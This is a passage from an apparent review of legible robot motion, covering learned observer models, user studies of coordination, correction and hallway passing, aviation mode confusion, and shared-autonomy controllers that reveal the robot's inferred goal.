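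A robot could instead learn its observer model from people's guesses. *SLOT-V* does this with a neural network that takes the hand's position relative to one object and returns a score for how strongly the position suggests that object. The software adds up each object's scores along the path and converts the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities match the proportion of people who guessed each object. The network scores one object at a time, so it works for any number of objects.

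The experiments used four handwritten legibility scores in place of human guesses. The researchers generated 100,000 random paths for a simulated arm in 250 scenes with two, three, five or six cubes, then tested the network on new scenes with four or eight. It agreed with Dragan and Srinivasa's score 92 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an inverse reinforcement learning method trained on the same paths. Its agreement with the other three scores ranged from 89 to nearly 100 percent.

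Real guesses would be much harder to obtain. The network needed about 10,000 labeled paths to reach 80 percent agreement, which the researchers consider too many for people to label. They suggest keeping a handwritten formula and learning only some of its parameters, which should need far fewer examples and may be more practical for fitting a model to one person. The network's sum also does not depend on the order of the points, so a hand that passed through them in reverse would get the same total, although its first moves matter most to someone trying to guess early.

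### Teaching people what to expect

The opposite approach is to keep the robot's C fixed and let people learn it. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, using videos of HERB reaching for a bottle. Before and after training, 25 people imagined how HERB would reach in each of six situations, then watched three different reaches and said which one, if any, they had expected. They chose the reach from HERB's planner 62 percent of the time before training and 77 percent after 13 examples. They did not improve on bottle positions that the training had left out.

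Another 24 people learned a less natural motion, in which HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Their accuracy rose only from 34 to 48 percent. When the choices included the more natural reach, 48 percent still picked it after training, and 43 percent picked the kind they had been trained on. People who saw 21 or 29 examples were no more accurate afterwards than those who saw 13, and the group with 29 did worst.

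This experiment concerned predictability, since everyone knew the goal. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues found a similar pattern for legibility. Thirty people watched Baxter, a real two-armed robot, reach for cups in three rounds of 50 reaches. They recognized the target sooner in later rounds. They improved most on the least legible type of path, the one with the smallest change in joint angles, but it never became as clear as the best one. Baxter replayed the same recorded movements in each round, so people may partly have memorized them. In both studies, practice helped but did not make up for motion that people found hard to interpret.

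Familiarity may also make people less careful. In another experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that the arm would miss them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimeters closer on average, and half were too close to be safe. The increase in unsafe positions was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), but a robot whose motion is easy to learn should still keep its own safety margin.

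### Explanations missing from the list

The standard model divides all its probability among the goals on the designer's list, but a person can also conclude that the robot is broken or is reaching for neither object. Suppose someone watching the arm reach for the tissue considers this third explanation alongside the two goals. Wasted effort makes either goal less probable, but a broken robot might do anything, so the third explanation gets the same weight for every path, set at 0.05 to make it unlikely at first. The table gives the probabilities when the hand is halfway along each path.

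| Path through | Tissue, if the person considers only the two goals | Tissue, with the third explanation | Broken or wants neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), the straight path | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| (3, 5) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| (5, 5) | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| (7, 5) | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

At (3, 5), the tissue has a weight of 0.481 and the cup 0.067, so the tissue's probability is 0.481 / (0.481 + 0.067 + 0.05) ≈ 0.80. At (5, 5), the tissue's weight falls to 0.067, barely more than the fixed 0.05. Wider detours are still evidence against the cup, but they are stronger evidence that the robot is broken. This fits the earlier finding that people who saw the most exaggerated path believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal.

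A planner that included the third explanation would stop exaggerating at some point even without a trust region, but someone would have to choose that explanation's weight. At a weight of 0.005, the detour through (5, 5) would be slightly better than the one through (3, 5), while modeling a person who had just seen the robot drop a cup would require a weight well above 0.05.

Robots that learn from people face the same problem when they interpret a person's actions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down so that it will carry cups close to the table. If height above the table is not among the preferences the robot considers, it will take the push as evidence for some other preference. The paper's method estimates the preference together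 with β, a coefficient for how efficiently the person acts. If the push looks inefficient under every preference the robot considers, the estimate of β falls and the robot infers less from the push.

An observer model could treat β the same way. With β at 1, the detour through (5, 5) gives the tissue a probability of 0.94. If the wasted effort led the observer to estimate β at about 0.1, the probability would be only 0.57. Bobu and colleagues caution that this check becomes weaker as the list of hypotheses grows, because one of them will usually fit a single action fairly well.

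### Straight and curved paths

In a crowded scene, a curve away from one object can take the hand towards another. Zhao and colleagues lined up 15 cups in front of Baxter and used ten of them as targets. Participants aimed a physical pointer at the cup they thought the robot was reaching for, and the researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the right one. Every reach lasted eight seconds. On average, people were quickest to identify the cup when the hand pointed at it and moved in a straight line, and slower when the hand pointed at it but followed a curve meant to exaggerate its goal.

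The paper presents this as a departure from the earlier finding that curved motion is more legible, but none of its pairwise tests found a significant difference between the straight and curved paths. The direction of the hand had a more reliable effect. On the same straight path, people settled on the correct cup significantly sooner when the hand pointed at it than when the hand pointed down at the table. The curved paths were also based on an idea developed for two objects. A planner that took all the cups into account would curve less when reaching for one in the middle, as in the earlier example of the glass. The study is therefore better evidence against exaggerating motion in every scene than against the legibility formula.

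*Through the Clutter* presents a planner for such scenes and an entropy-based measure of clutter. It reports that the planner's motion was significantly more legible than that of existing methods in an in-person study with Baxter robots and a tool-sorting scene.

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, found that exaggeration could make things worse even with two objects. They first studied how people make a reach clear to one another. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles five centimeters apart. In one condition the experimenter ignored them, and in the other he watched while they tried to show their choice through motion alone. When he watched, they took longer (750 milliseconds instead of 650) and opened their hand widest earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. Few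 noticeably exaggerated their path, although the video would not have shown a deviation of a centimeter or two.

The researchers then animated a simulated arm with every combination of these four cues: slower motion, earlier hand opening, a changed grip and an exaggerated path. Thirty people stopped each video when they were sure of the target. Their score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. The average score was 0.53 without any cues. Exaggeration alone raised it to 0.63, while slower motion with a changed grip lowered it to 0.46 and all four cues together lowered it to 0.44. The scoring somewhat favors slow motion, because the time a person takes to press a key is a smaller fraction of a longer video, but this does not explain why exaggeration did so badly.

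The robot's appearance also seems to matter. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of generating motion and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and on how success was measured. Kebüde and colleagues summarize that work as showing that straight, simple motions can be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot is. The strongest evidence for exaggeration comes from a dot on a screen, which has no hand or grip to reveal its goal. With an arm, a designer should probably try pointing the hand at the object before trying a curved path.

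### Motion seen from the side

Kebüde and colleagues suspect that exaggeration failed partly because participants saw the arm on a flat screen, from a single viewpoint that made depth hard to judge. People watching a robot in person can have the same difficulty. Suppose someone sits at the left edge of the table with their eyes level with the tabletop, so that the tissue is directly behind the cup. The straight path and the detour through (3, 5) differ only in how far the hand is from this person, so they look almost identical. The detour takes the robot extra effort but doesn't help the person tell which object the robot is reaching for.

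Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, solve this by measuring cost in the image the person sees. Their planner projects the path and the objects onto a plane, as a camera would, and applies the usual legibility formula there. If the person looks slightly down at the table, the farther object appears higher in the image. The planner therefore exaggerates the motion upwards on the way to the tissue, which takes no more effort than the sideways detour would.

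Objects can also hide the hand completely. In the paper's model, the observer remembers where the hand disappeared and how long ago, and uses the noisily rational model to estimate where it might be now. Once the hand reappears, its hidden route no longer affects the posterior, because the cost so far cancels out. Exaggerating the motion while the hand is hidden therefore doesn't make the robot's goal clearer, so the planner exaggerates only where the person can see the hand.

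The researchers tested both ideas online. They stopped each video at three moments and asked people to name the goal and rate their confidence. In the first study, with 94 responses, a dot passed behind a screen with a small window. Only the new planner sent the dot past the window. Its path scored higher (p = 0.010), mainly at the middle moment, and the difference nearly disappeared once the dot was visible again, as the model predicts. The second study, with 196 responses, showed the dot from the side, and the path planned for that viewpoint scored higher (p = 0.040). But scores for both paths dropped near the end, when the dot moved down towards its goal and several people thought it was changing goals.

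A third study used a simulated arm seen from two viewpoints and collected 278 responses. People named the right goal 44 percent of the time when the planner accounted for their viewpoint and 20 percent when it did not. The paper's illustrations show two objects. If the arm study also used two, random guesses would be right half the time, so people did worse than chance even with the better motion. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that moving the arm differently may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest using the robot's head and torso as well.

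### Several observers and divided attention

A path planned for a viewer in one seat may be unclear to a viewer in another. The upward exaggeration, for instance, is less legible to someone who can judge all the distances correctly. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed a method for robot waiters that places legible movements where a particular customer can easily see them. According to Yammanuru and colleagues, Taylor's group found it hard to keep the robot legible to several people whose fields of view overlapped.

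Yammanuru and colleagues handle several observers by calculating a separate legibility score for each one, based only on the part of the path that person can see. The planner adds up the weighted scores, and the weight can be negative for an observer who should not learn the goal. A cooperative observer who never sees the robot adds nothing to the total, so the total favors paths that pass through every cooperative observer's view. Because the sum has no usable gradient, the planner searches by trying random variations of the path.

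Maximizing the sum of people's scores can still leave one person with a low score. Scores of 0.95 and 0.55 have the same sum as two scores of 0.75, but the person with 0.55 is nearly guessing. A designer could prevent this by maximizing the lowest score instead, though the robot's motion would then be somewhat less clear to the person with the better view.

Even a person with a clear view may be looking at something else, like the distracted pedestrians whom Goyal and colleagues studied. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a planner by Dadvar and colleagues that treats people as "noisy sensors" who may miss or misunderstand a signal. The planner chooses the robot's path and explicit signals together, so the robot does not have to rely on motion alone.

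Distraction may also make the choice of motion more important. In Zhao and colleagues' pilot trials, people answered through a web page, which took more mental effort than the physical pointer. The gap between the most and least legible path types was wider in the pilot than in the main study. The pilot also used reaches of different durations, so this is only weak evidence that distracted people depend more on clear motion than the attentive participants in most laboratory studies do.

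## Effects on coordination and correction in user studies

In most of the studies described so far, people watched a robot and named its goal. Someone working with a robot also has to act on that judgment, for example by fetching something or stepping aside. Recognizing the goal sooner may not improve the work, because the person may hesitate or may need to know something else.

### Filling tea orders

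In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four colored cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the same color. Each round had four orders. People knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two back ones, so they had to work out its goal only for the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, while the back cups were closer together and farther from the robot. This made the third order ambiguous, and the researchers used it as their main test.

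Each participant completed one round with each type of motion, in an order that varied between participants. The predictable motion minimized the squared-speed cost, and the legible motion came from Dragan and Srinivasa's gradient method. For the functional motion, the researchers generated several paths with a random-sampling planner and chose the one with the lowest legibility score, so the study tested functional motion at close to its least legible.

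In the third order, coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others (p < 0.0001). In the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well because the cups were far apart, so a direct reach already made the goal clear.

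Total time, measured until the last ingredient reached the tray, did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). The researchers saw in the videos that some people who had recognized the cup early looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. The statistical test may also have been too weak, because its degrees of freedom (2 and 51) fit a comparison of 54 different people, although the same 18 people tried all three motions. Fifteen of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion, and a simple sign test on that count gives p ≈ 0.008.

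Legible motion therefore probably saved people some time. The person and robot may not have completed the orders sooner, though, because the robot generally took longer on its part than the person did. The researchers also gave every path the same duration, so the experiment left out the extra time a legible detour normally takes.

At the end, participants chose which motion they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Legible motion scored higher than predictable motion on these choices combined (p < 0.01), and 12 of the 18 participants preferred it. On separate scales for qualities such as fluency, trust and safety, participants rated functional motion well below the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Their main complaint about functional motion was that it made coordinating difficult. Some thought its erratic path was deliberate, and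 one said that the robot "tricked me." Most participants were comfortable working while the arm was still moving.

People tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, contrary to what Dragan and colleagues had expected. Some described the legible motion as direct or efficient and wrongly thought that the predictable motion had first headed for the other cup. The researchers concluded that people rationalize, coming to see whichever motion makes the job easier as the one they would have expected.

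As support, they report a correlation of 0.91 between the ratings of legibility and predictability. But this includes the functional motion, which people rated low on both scales, and that alone would produce a high correlation. People's written comments on the motions are better evidence. The online test described earlier, in which most of the 16 participants chose the predictable path, was a follow-up to this study without the shared task, and it supports the same conclusion. If designers wait until users have worked with a robot to ask how predictable it was, the answers may therefore mainly reflect how easy the work was.

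### Supervising a robot that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color. Unlike the robot in the tea task, which never took a wrong cup, this one made errors, and participants could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful placements would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed prepared paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

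The competent version of the robot was on course to succeed in 75 percent of its placements, and the incompetent version in 25 percent. Half of the failures would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong color, and the other half would have narrowly missed the holes. The robot's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible. In the illegible motion, the robot first headed for holes other than its target. Each combination of competence and motion had ten participants.

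Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of legible motion on how accurately people foresaw failures, and no evidence that people stepped in earlier. Both benefits would be expected if legible motion reveals the goal sooner. With the competent robot, people stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the incompetent robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. Ten people per condition are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the average was slightly later with legible motion for both robots.

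The robot's competence made more difference. When the motion was legible, people corrected the competent robot with 16 percent of its path still to go, compared with 4 percent for the incompetent robot. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they assumed people would trust a competent robot for longer. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Their test treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

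Another problem is that the reported accuracy rates do not fit the number of corrections. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8 percent of the competent robot's, and that people needlessly corrected 2.0 percent of the incompetent robot's successes and 9.8 percent of the competent robot's. Without corrections, the incompetent robot would have failed 1,440 times and succeeded 480 times across its 30 supervisors. At the reported rates, those supervisors would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411.

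The count fits if the labels on the rates are swapped. The 11.3 percent would be the share of uncorrected placements that were failures, and the share of failures that people missed would be 4.1 percent, which the paper reports under the other label. For the competent robot, the share of failures missed would be 7.1 percent. People would then have missed more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted, and needlessly corrected about 6 percent of successes with either robot. The paper suggests that a competent robot might make occasional harmless mistakes to reduce needless corrections, but it would be unwise to follow this suggestion until someone checks the labels against the data. The lack of a legibility effect does not depend on the labels.

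The study also examined how people corrected the robot. Software that learns from corrections often assumes that people trade precision against physical effort, so more strenuous corrections should be more precise. With the incompetent robot, the correlation between effort and precision was 0.18 when the motion was predictable and 0.01 when it was legible (p = 0.0075). If this difference is real, the software should not treat a more strenuous correction as more precise when the robot moves legibly.

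The evidence for it is thin, though. A correlation of 0.18 is weak, and each of these figures comes from more than 450 corrections by only ten people. The p-value is also uncorrected, and it comes from one of the eleven comparisons the paper lists. The researchers' correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.0045 if applied to all eleven.

Legible motion may have made little difference because people waited so long to intervene. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a larger version of the data set, with 120 people and 3,585 corrections. For a later analysis, Wang and Fitzgerald kept only the 876 corrections made in the first 90 percent of the planned movement. Roughly three-quarters of all corrections must therefore have come in the last tenth, when almost any motion makes the goal clear.

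Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald also trained a neural network to predict when people would step in, using seven features of the robot's motion, including the standard legibility score. When they removed one feature at a time, the predictions got worse without efficiency, direction or steadiness of movement, but they do not report such a loss for legibility. People may still have responded to legibility, because a hand that heads efficiently for the correct hole also tends to score as legible, so the network could recover much of that information from the remaining features.

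### Passing a robot in a hallway

A person who meets a robot in a hallway has to act within seconds. If the robot fails to predict the person's movement, it can surprise them and cause a reaction that it also did not predict, so the two briefly dodge back and forth. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) call this a "reciprocal dance" in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*.

Goyal and colleagues tested which information helps people avoid this. In their first study, 45 people played factory inspectors in a hallway two meters wide. They walked back and forth to put stickers on a board at each end, while a slow robot came towards them on every trip. Each person encountered five navigation methods:

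- **No legibility:** the robot made progress and avoided collisions.
- **Destination:** it was also rewarded for showing which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** it picked a passing side at random before the encounter and steered to show it.
- **Adaptive side:** it predicted which side the person would take and signaled the other one.
- **Social momentum:** it reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from the movements of both.

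| Method | Conflict-resolution time | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three methods that signaled a side settled how the robot and participant would pass each other about a second or more before the closest point. They also produced the smoother walking mentioned earlier. Signaling the destination did not, and participants complained that this robot ignored their position. Since the efficient path to the far end runs straight down the hallway, rewarding the robot for showing its destination encourages it to stay on that path when it should move aside.

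The adaptive methods communicated with the person and also moved the robot out of their way. The fixed-side method better isolates the effect of communication, since its randomly chosen side was often inconvenient for the person. It still produced earlier resolution and smoother walking than no legibility, but people rated it no more competent. So a clear signal seems to have helped people coordinate, while the better ratings depended on the robot adapting to them.

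Local custom is unlikely to explain the fixed-side method's advantage. Pedestrians often share a habit of passing on one side, which could have influenced the results, but the fixed-side method did better while following this habit less. People and robots passed on the same side in 69 percent of all encounters. They did so in only about half of encounters with the fixed-side method, compared with 76 to 81 percent with no legibility or a destination signal.

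### Attention and distraction

To describe a distracted pedestrian, Goyal and colleagues add an attention parameter λ to the observer model. If C_g is the cost of the robot's movement under intention g, the observer gives that intention the probability

P(g) = exp(−C_g / λ) / Σ exp(−C_g′ / λ),

where the sum runs over all the intentions the observer considers. Here λ is the inverse of the coefficient β in the noisily rational model. A small λ describes an attentive person who draws firm conclusions from small differences in cost. As λ grows, the probabilities approach equality.

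If a robot's movement has a cost one unit lower for passing on the left than for passing on the right, an observer with λ = 1 gives "left" a probability of 0.73. With λ = 4, the probability is only 0.56, and the cost difference would have to be four times as large to restore it to 0.73. A robot that detected that a person was distracted would therefore exaggerate its movement more. λ models distraction as weaker inference from a movement the person has fully seen, but someone looking at a phone may miss the first half of it.

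The second study used the phone task described earlier and had 45 new participants. The researchers compared the adaptive-side method, social momentum and no legibility, and took their undistracted comparison group from the first study. The phone task distracted people as intended. They rated mental demand at 8.6 on average on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 without the task, and walked more slowly.

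In a study by Goyal and colleagues, legible motion helped people coordinate with the robot. Conflict-resolution time averaged 2.35 seconds with social momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive-side method and 0.81 with no legibility. People also changed speed less abruptly with social momentum than with no legibility (p < 0.05). The researchers had predicted that legibility would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this.

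The conflict-resolution times are hard to compare across the two studies. They were longer under distraction for all three methods, even though people who understood the robot later should have had shorter times. Slower walking accounts for only a small part of the increase, so the measure must reflect more than understanding. The robot's top speed of 0.33 meters per second also gave distracted people plenty of time to react. The study shows that two existing methods still work under distraction, but it does not test the parameter λ. The researchers left estimating λ during an encounter and adjusting the robot's motion to it for future work.

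### Carrying, handing over and sorting

The passing side also matters when a person and a robot carry something together. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, 24 people each held one end of a light stick and moved it with a robot past an obstacle. The robot estimated how likely its partner thought they were to pass on each side, and its planner penalized the partner's uncertainty. The penalty is highest when the two sides seem equally likely and falls to zero when the partner is sure, so it leads the planner to favor communication only while the partner is unsure.

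The teams succeeded in 71 of 72 trials with this planner and in 64 of 72 without the uncertainty term. People rated the communicating robot as more fluent, more competent and less discomforting. Among successful trials, however, completion time (28.5 and 28.9 seconds) and the abruptness of people's movements did not differ significantly. The teams also took wider paths around the obstacle with the communicating robot, and the extra clearance may have prevented failures by itself. The ratings may also have been influenced by the researchers telling people how often they had succeeded just before handing them the questionnaire.

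Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, used virtual reality to study how people take a small peg from a robot arm. The person knows the robot's goal but has to work out how to approach the peg. The 24 participants performed better when they could see the required pickup orientation earlier. Smooth changes of speed also helped, apparently because the robot slowed down just before the pickup rather than because its whole movement resembled a human's. The experiments were exploratory and the virtual arm posed no risk of collision, but the results suggest that a robot handing over an object should turn it early and slow down at the end.

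The arrangement of objects can also change which method works best. The planner from *Through the Clutter* was more legible than an existing one in a cluttered scene of 20 objects, but the two did not differ significantly with five objects in a row. A planner that works well with a few objects may therefore not be the best choice for a crowded workbench. The 40 participants only observed, so the study does not show whether a shared sorting task would have gone faster.

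### When legible motion helps

| Task | What the person needed to know | Did efficient motion show it early? | Did knowing early help? | Result of more legible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea order, cups far apart | Which ingredients to fetch | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Tea order, cups close together | Which ingredients to fetch | No | Yes | Coordination time a third shorter |
| Correcting placements | Whether the shape would miss its hole | Only partly | Hardly | No detectable effect on accuracy or timing |
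| Hallway, destination signal | Which side to pass on | No | Yes | No improvement |
| Hallway, side signal | Which side to pass on | No | Yes | Earlier resolution, smoother walking |
| Carrying a stick | Which side of the obstacle to take | No | Yes | More successes, no time saved |

A designer can use the observer model to check in advance how legible the efficient path is. This check would have shown that the efficient path was more legible for one tea order than for the other.

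Choosing what the robot should reveal is harder. A planner built for four colored holes can show which hole the robot is aiming at, but not that it will set the shape down just beside the right one, because that outcome is not among the planner's goals. Half of the failures in the correction study were of this type. The other half were wrong-color failures, where people could benefit from seeing the target early. A study that analyzed these separately would test legibility more fairly.

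Even useful information may save little time on a single action. In the small-grid simulations of *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, a legible leader saved its team between half a step and one step per item collected. Such gains could add up over a long job if people act on what they infer. The people who kept looking back during the tea task had filled only a few orders with each type of motion, and they might have checked less with more practice.

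The most important difference between these tasks may be the consequence of acting late. A pedestrian who recognizes the passing side too late has to swerve. In the correction study, redirecting a shape at the last moment still counted as a success, so people had little reason to predict the robot's goal early. They could not wait that long with a robot pouring hot water. Repeating the study with a penalty for late corrections would help show whether legible motion does not help a supervisor or whether this task gave people no reason to use it.

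## Showing the person which goal the robot has inferred

In the placement study, most people corrected the robot only near the end of its movement. Pilots who supervise automated aircraft also tend to notice errors late, and researchers were studying the reasons about two decades before Dragan and colleagues defined legibility.

One reason to show the person the inferred goal is mode confusion, a person's mistaken idea of which mode or state an automated system is in. Mode confusion is dangerous because the same input can do different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how it contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, the pilot's selection of a lower altitude also switched the automation into a mode that set the engines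 to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew realized this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65 percent did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust. Only four managed the automation without any mistakes, and one of them followed standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

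An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that crews usually discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior, such as flying through an altitude where it should have leveled off, and rarely from the displays. The risk was greatest when the system acted without an immediate instruction, the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. A robot arm that acts on a guess about its user's goal can easily meet all three conditions.

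### Hidden modes and unannounced help

The Kinova JACO is a wheelchair-mounted arm with six joints and a gripper, but its joystick has only three axes. The user has to switch between modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers, and a pattern of four lights shows which mode is active. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed three people who used the arm every day. These users said that remembering the current mode took a lot of concentration. Simple tasks such as eating also required so many separate movements that the users often left them to their caregivers.

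The researchers then asked six able-bodied people to dial a phone, pour water and unscrew a jar with a similar arm. Switching modes took up 17.4 percent of their time, and they did not get faster at it over about half an hour. This figure does not measure how often they were mistaken about the mode.

A robot can remove that work by switching modes itself, but the switch may surprise the user. Herlant and colleagues tested automatic switching on 13 people who steered a simulated dot around obstacles, without telling them in which trials it would happen. The first switch startled many of them, yet all but two soon strongly preferred the help. They adapted quickly, probably because the software switched at about the same time they would have. If an arm guessed wrong, its switches would not match the user's own in this way. *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (2023)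 warns that users would find a system unpredictable if it changed what the joystick does without notice, and recommends letting them make the final decision.

Help can also start too early. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, to work with a person on assembly tasks. The robot sometimes began to hand over a tool before the person had reached for it. The models produce movements in batches, and some batches in the training data began while the robot was waiting and ended with it already moving. The models therefore learned to move sometimes in scenes where the robot should wait. The researchers reduced these false starts by steering the model's output as it ran. In a study with 16 people, the steered robot worked faster and failed less often than one that replanned more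 often to avoid long batches.

Occasional corrections from the user can greatly reduce a self-driving wheelchair's collisions. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), the same chair had 158 collisions when it drove itself, 27 under manual control and 18 under shared control. Users gave about a quarter as much input under shared control as under manual control. The study did not test whether they knew what the chair was about to do, but they could hardly have corrected it in time without some idea.

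### The shared-autonomy loop

An arm that infers its user's goal has another hidden state, the robot belief. Under shared autonomy, the robot repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Read the user's command from the joystick.
2. Update the belief, by multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would give this command.
3. Choose an assistive command, usually a movement towards the most probable goal.
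4. Blend the two commands and move.

The usual formula for the last step is

u = (1 − α) u_H + α u_R,

where u_H is the user's command, u_R is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control. At α = 0 the user has all the control, and at α = 1 the robot does. Many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident. Details vary between systems. The controller that Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, built for a grasping task assigns a probability to every way of grasping every object. It adds these up for each object and helps only when one object passes 50 percent.

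The earlier example shows why efficient help hides the robot's belief about the goal. The hand is at (0, 0), with the tissue at (2, 10) and the cup at (−2, 10). Suppose the robot has half the control and has wrongly inferred that the user wants the cup. The user pushes towards the tissue, the robot's command points towards the cup, and the hand moves straight ahead. If the robot had inferred the tissue, the hand would have followed the user's push. The two movements differ by only 11 degrees, and a user who noticed the difference could easily attribute it to an imprecise push.

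Some designers deliberately hide the assistance. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) aims to keep it as invisible as possible, because users may be more willing to adopt an arm that feels like the manual version. Its method instead improves the robot's inference by choosing the control mode in which the user's next movement will reveal the most about the goal. This should make wrong guesses rarer, but the user still cannot see when the robot has guessed wrong.

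People notice how much control they have lost. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people grasp objects with an arm at five levels of α. The arm always headed for the right object. As α rose, its paths became shorter, but people felt less strongly that it was obeying them and that they were causing its movements. Most could distinguish levels that differed by 0.2 or more.

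Across all trials, longer paths were correlated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). The researchers varied α, which affected both, so the correlation does not show that efficient movement itself makes people feel less in control. When people could set α with a dial, they left it at the starting value of 0.5 in two-thirds of trials, so that value may have influenced the average choice more than their preferences did.

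Collier and colleagues suggest tracking the sense of agency through the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. By this measure, exaggerating the robot's motion to show the inferred goal may also make the user feel less in control. If the robot correctly infers that the user wants the tissue but exaggerates by steering 30 degrees to the right of the user's push, an equal blend of the two commands moves the hand 15 degrees away from that push.

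### Choosing each movement to reveal the belief

Since the user can push the arm off any planned path, Liu and colleagues score one action at a time. For an action a, the score is

L(a) = log P(a | G*) − log max P(a | G),

where G* is the goal the robot considers most probable and the maximum is over all the other goals. P(a | G) is the probability that a user with goal G would make that movement. The score is zero if the action fits the inferred goal and its closest rival equally well, positive if it fits the inferred goal better, and negative if it fits the rival better.

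The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of

λL(a) − (distance to G* after the action).

The weight λ sets how much progress the robot will give up for clarity, and λ = 0 gives ordinary shared autonomy. The table compares two steps from the starting position, each one unit long, using a coefficient of 1 in the noisily rational model.

| Step | Progress towards the tissue | Progress towards the cup | L(a) | Distance left to the tissue |
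|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the tissue | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 9.20 |
| Turned 30 degrees further right | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 9.35 |

The turned step makes 15 percent less progress than the direct step but has more than three times the legibility score. The robot would choose the turned step over the direct one if λ exceeded about 0.76. In the actual method, the robot compares many directions within a cone around the direct one. The cone limits how far any step can deviate, much as a trust region limits a whole path.

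The robot's share of control depends on its confidence and its distance from the goal. With the settings Liu and colleagues used,

α = 0.4 + 0.4 · c · n.

The confidence factor c is 0 until the inferred goal reaches a probability of 60 percent, then rises steadily to 1 at 100 percent. The nearness factor n rises from 0 to 1 as the distance to the goal shrinks from 80 to 10 percent of the workspace diagonal. When the inferred goal has a probability of 90 percent, the robot's share is 0.49 at a distance of 60 percent of the diagonal and 0.61 at 30 percent.

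This rule gives the robot the smallest share of control far from the goal, which weakens the legible movement early on, when the user could benefit most from it. It also gives the robot full control whenever the user lets go of the joystick, even if its estimate of the goal is uncertain, so a user who lets go because they are confused will not stop the arm. In Collier and colleagues' system, by contrast, the arm moved only while the user was operating the joystick.

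### Two user studies of legible shared autonomy

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 people, who steered a dot towards one of two targets on a screen. From the starting point, the targets were only about 2 degrees apart. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked the participant whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. Each participant completed five of these trials at each setting of λ, then rated each setting after one further trial.

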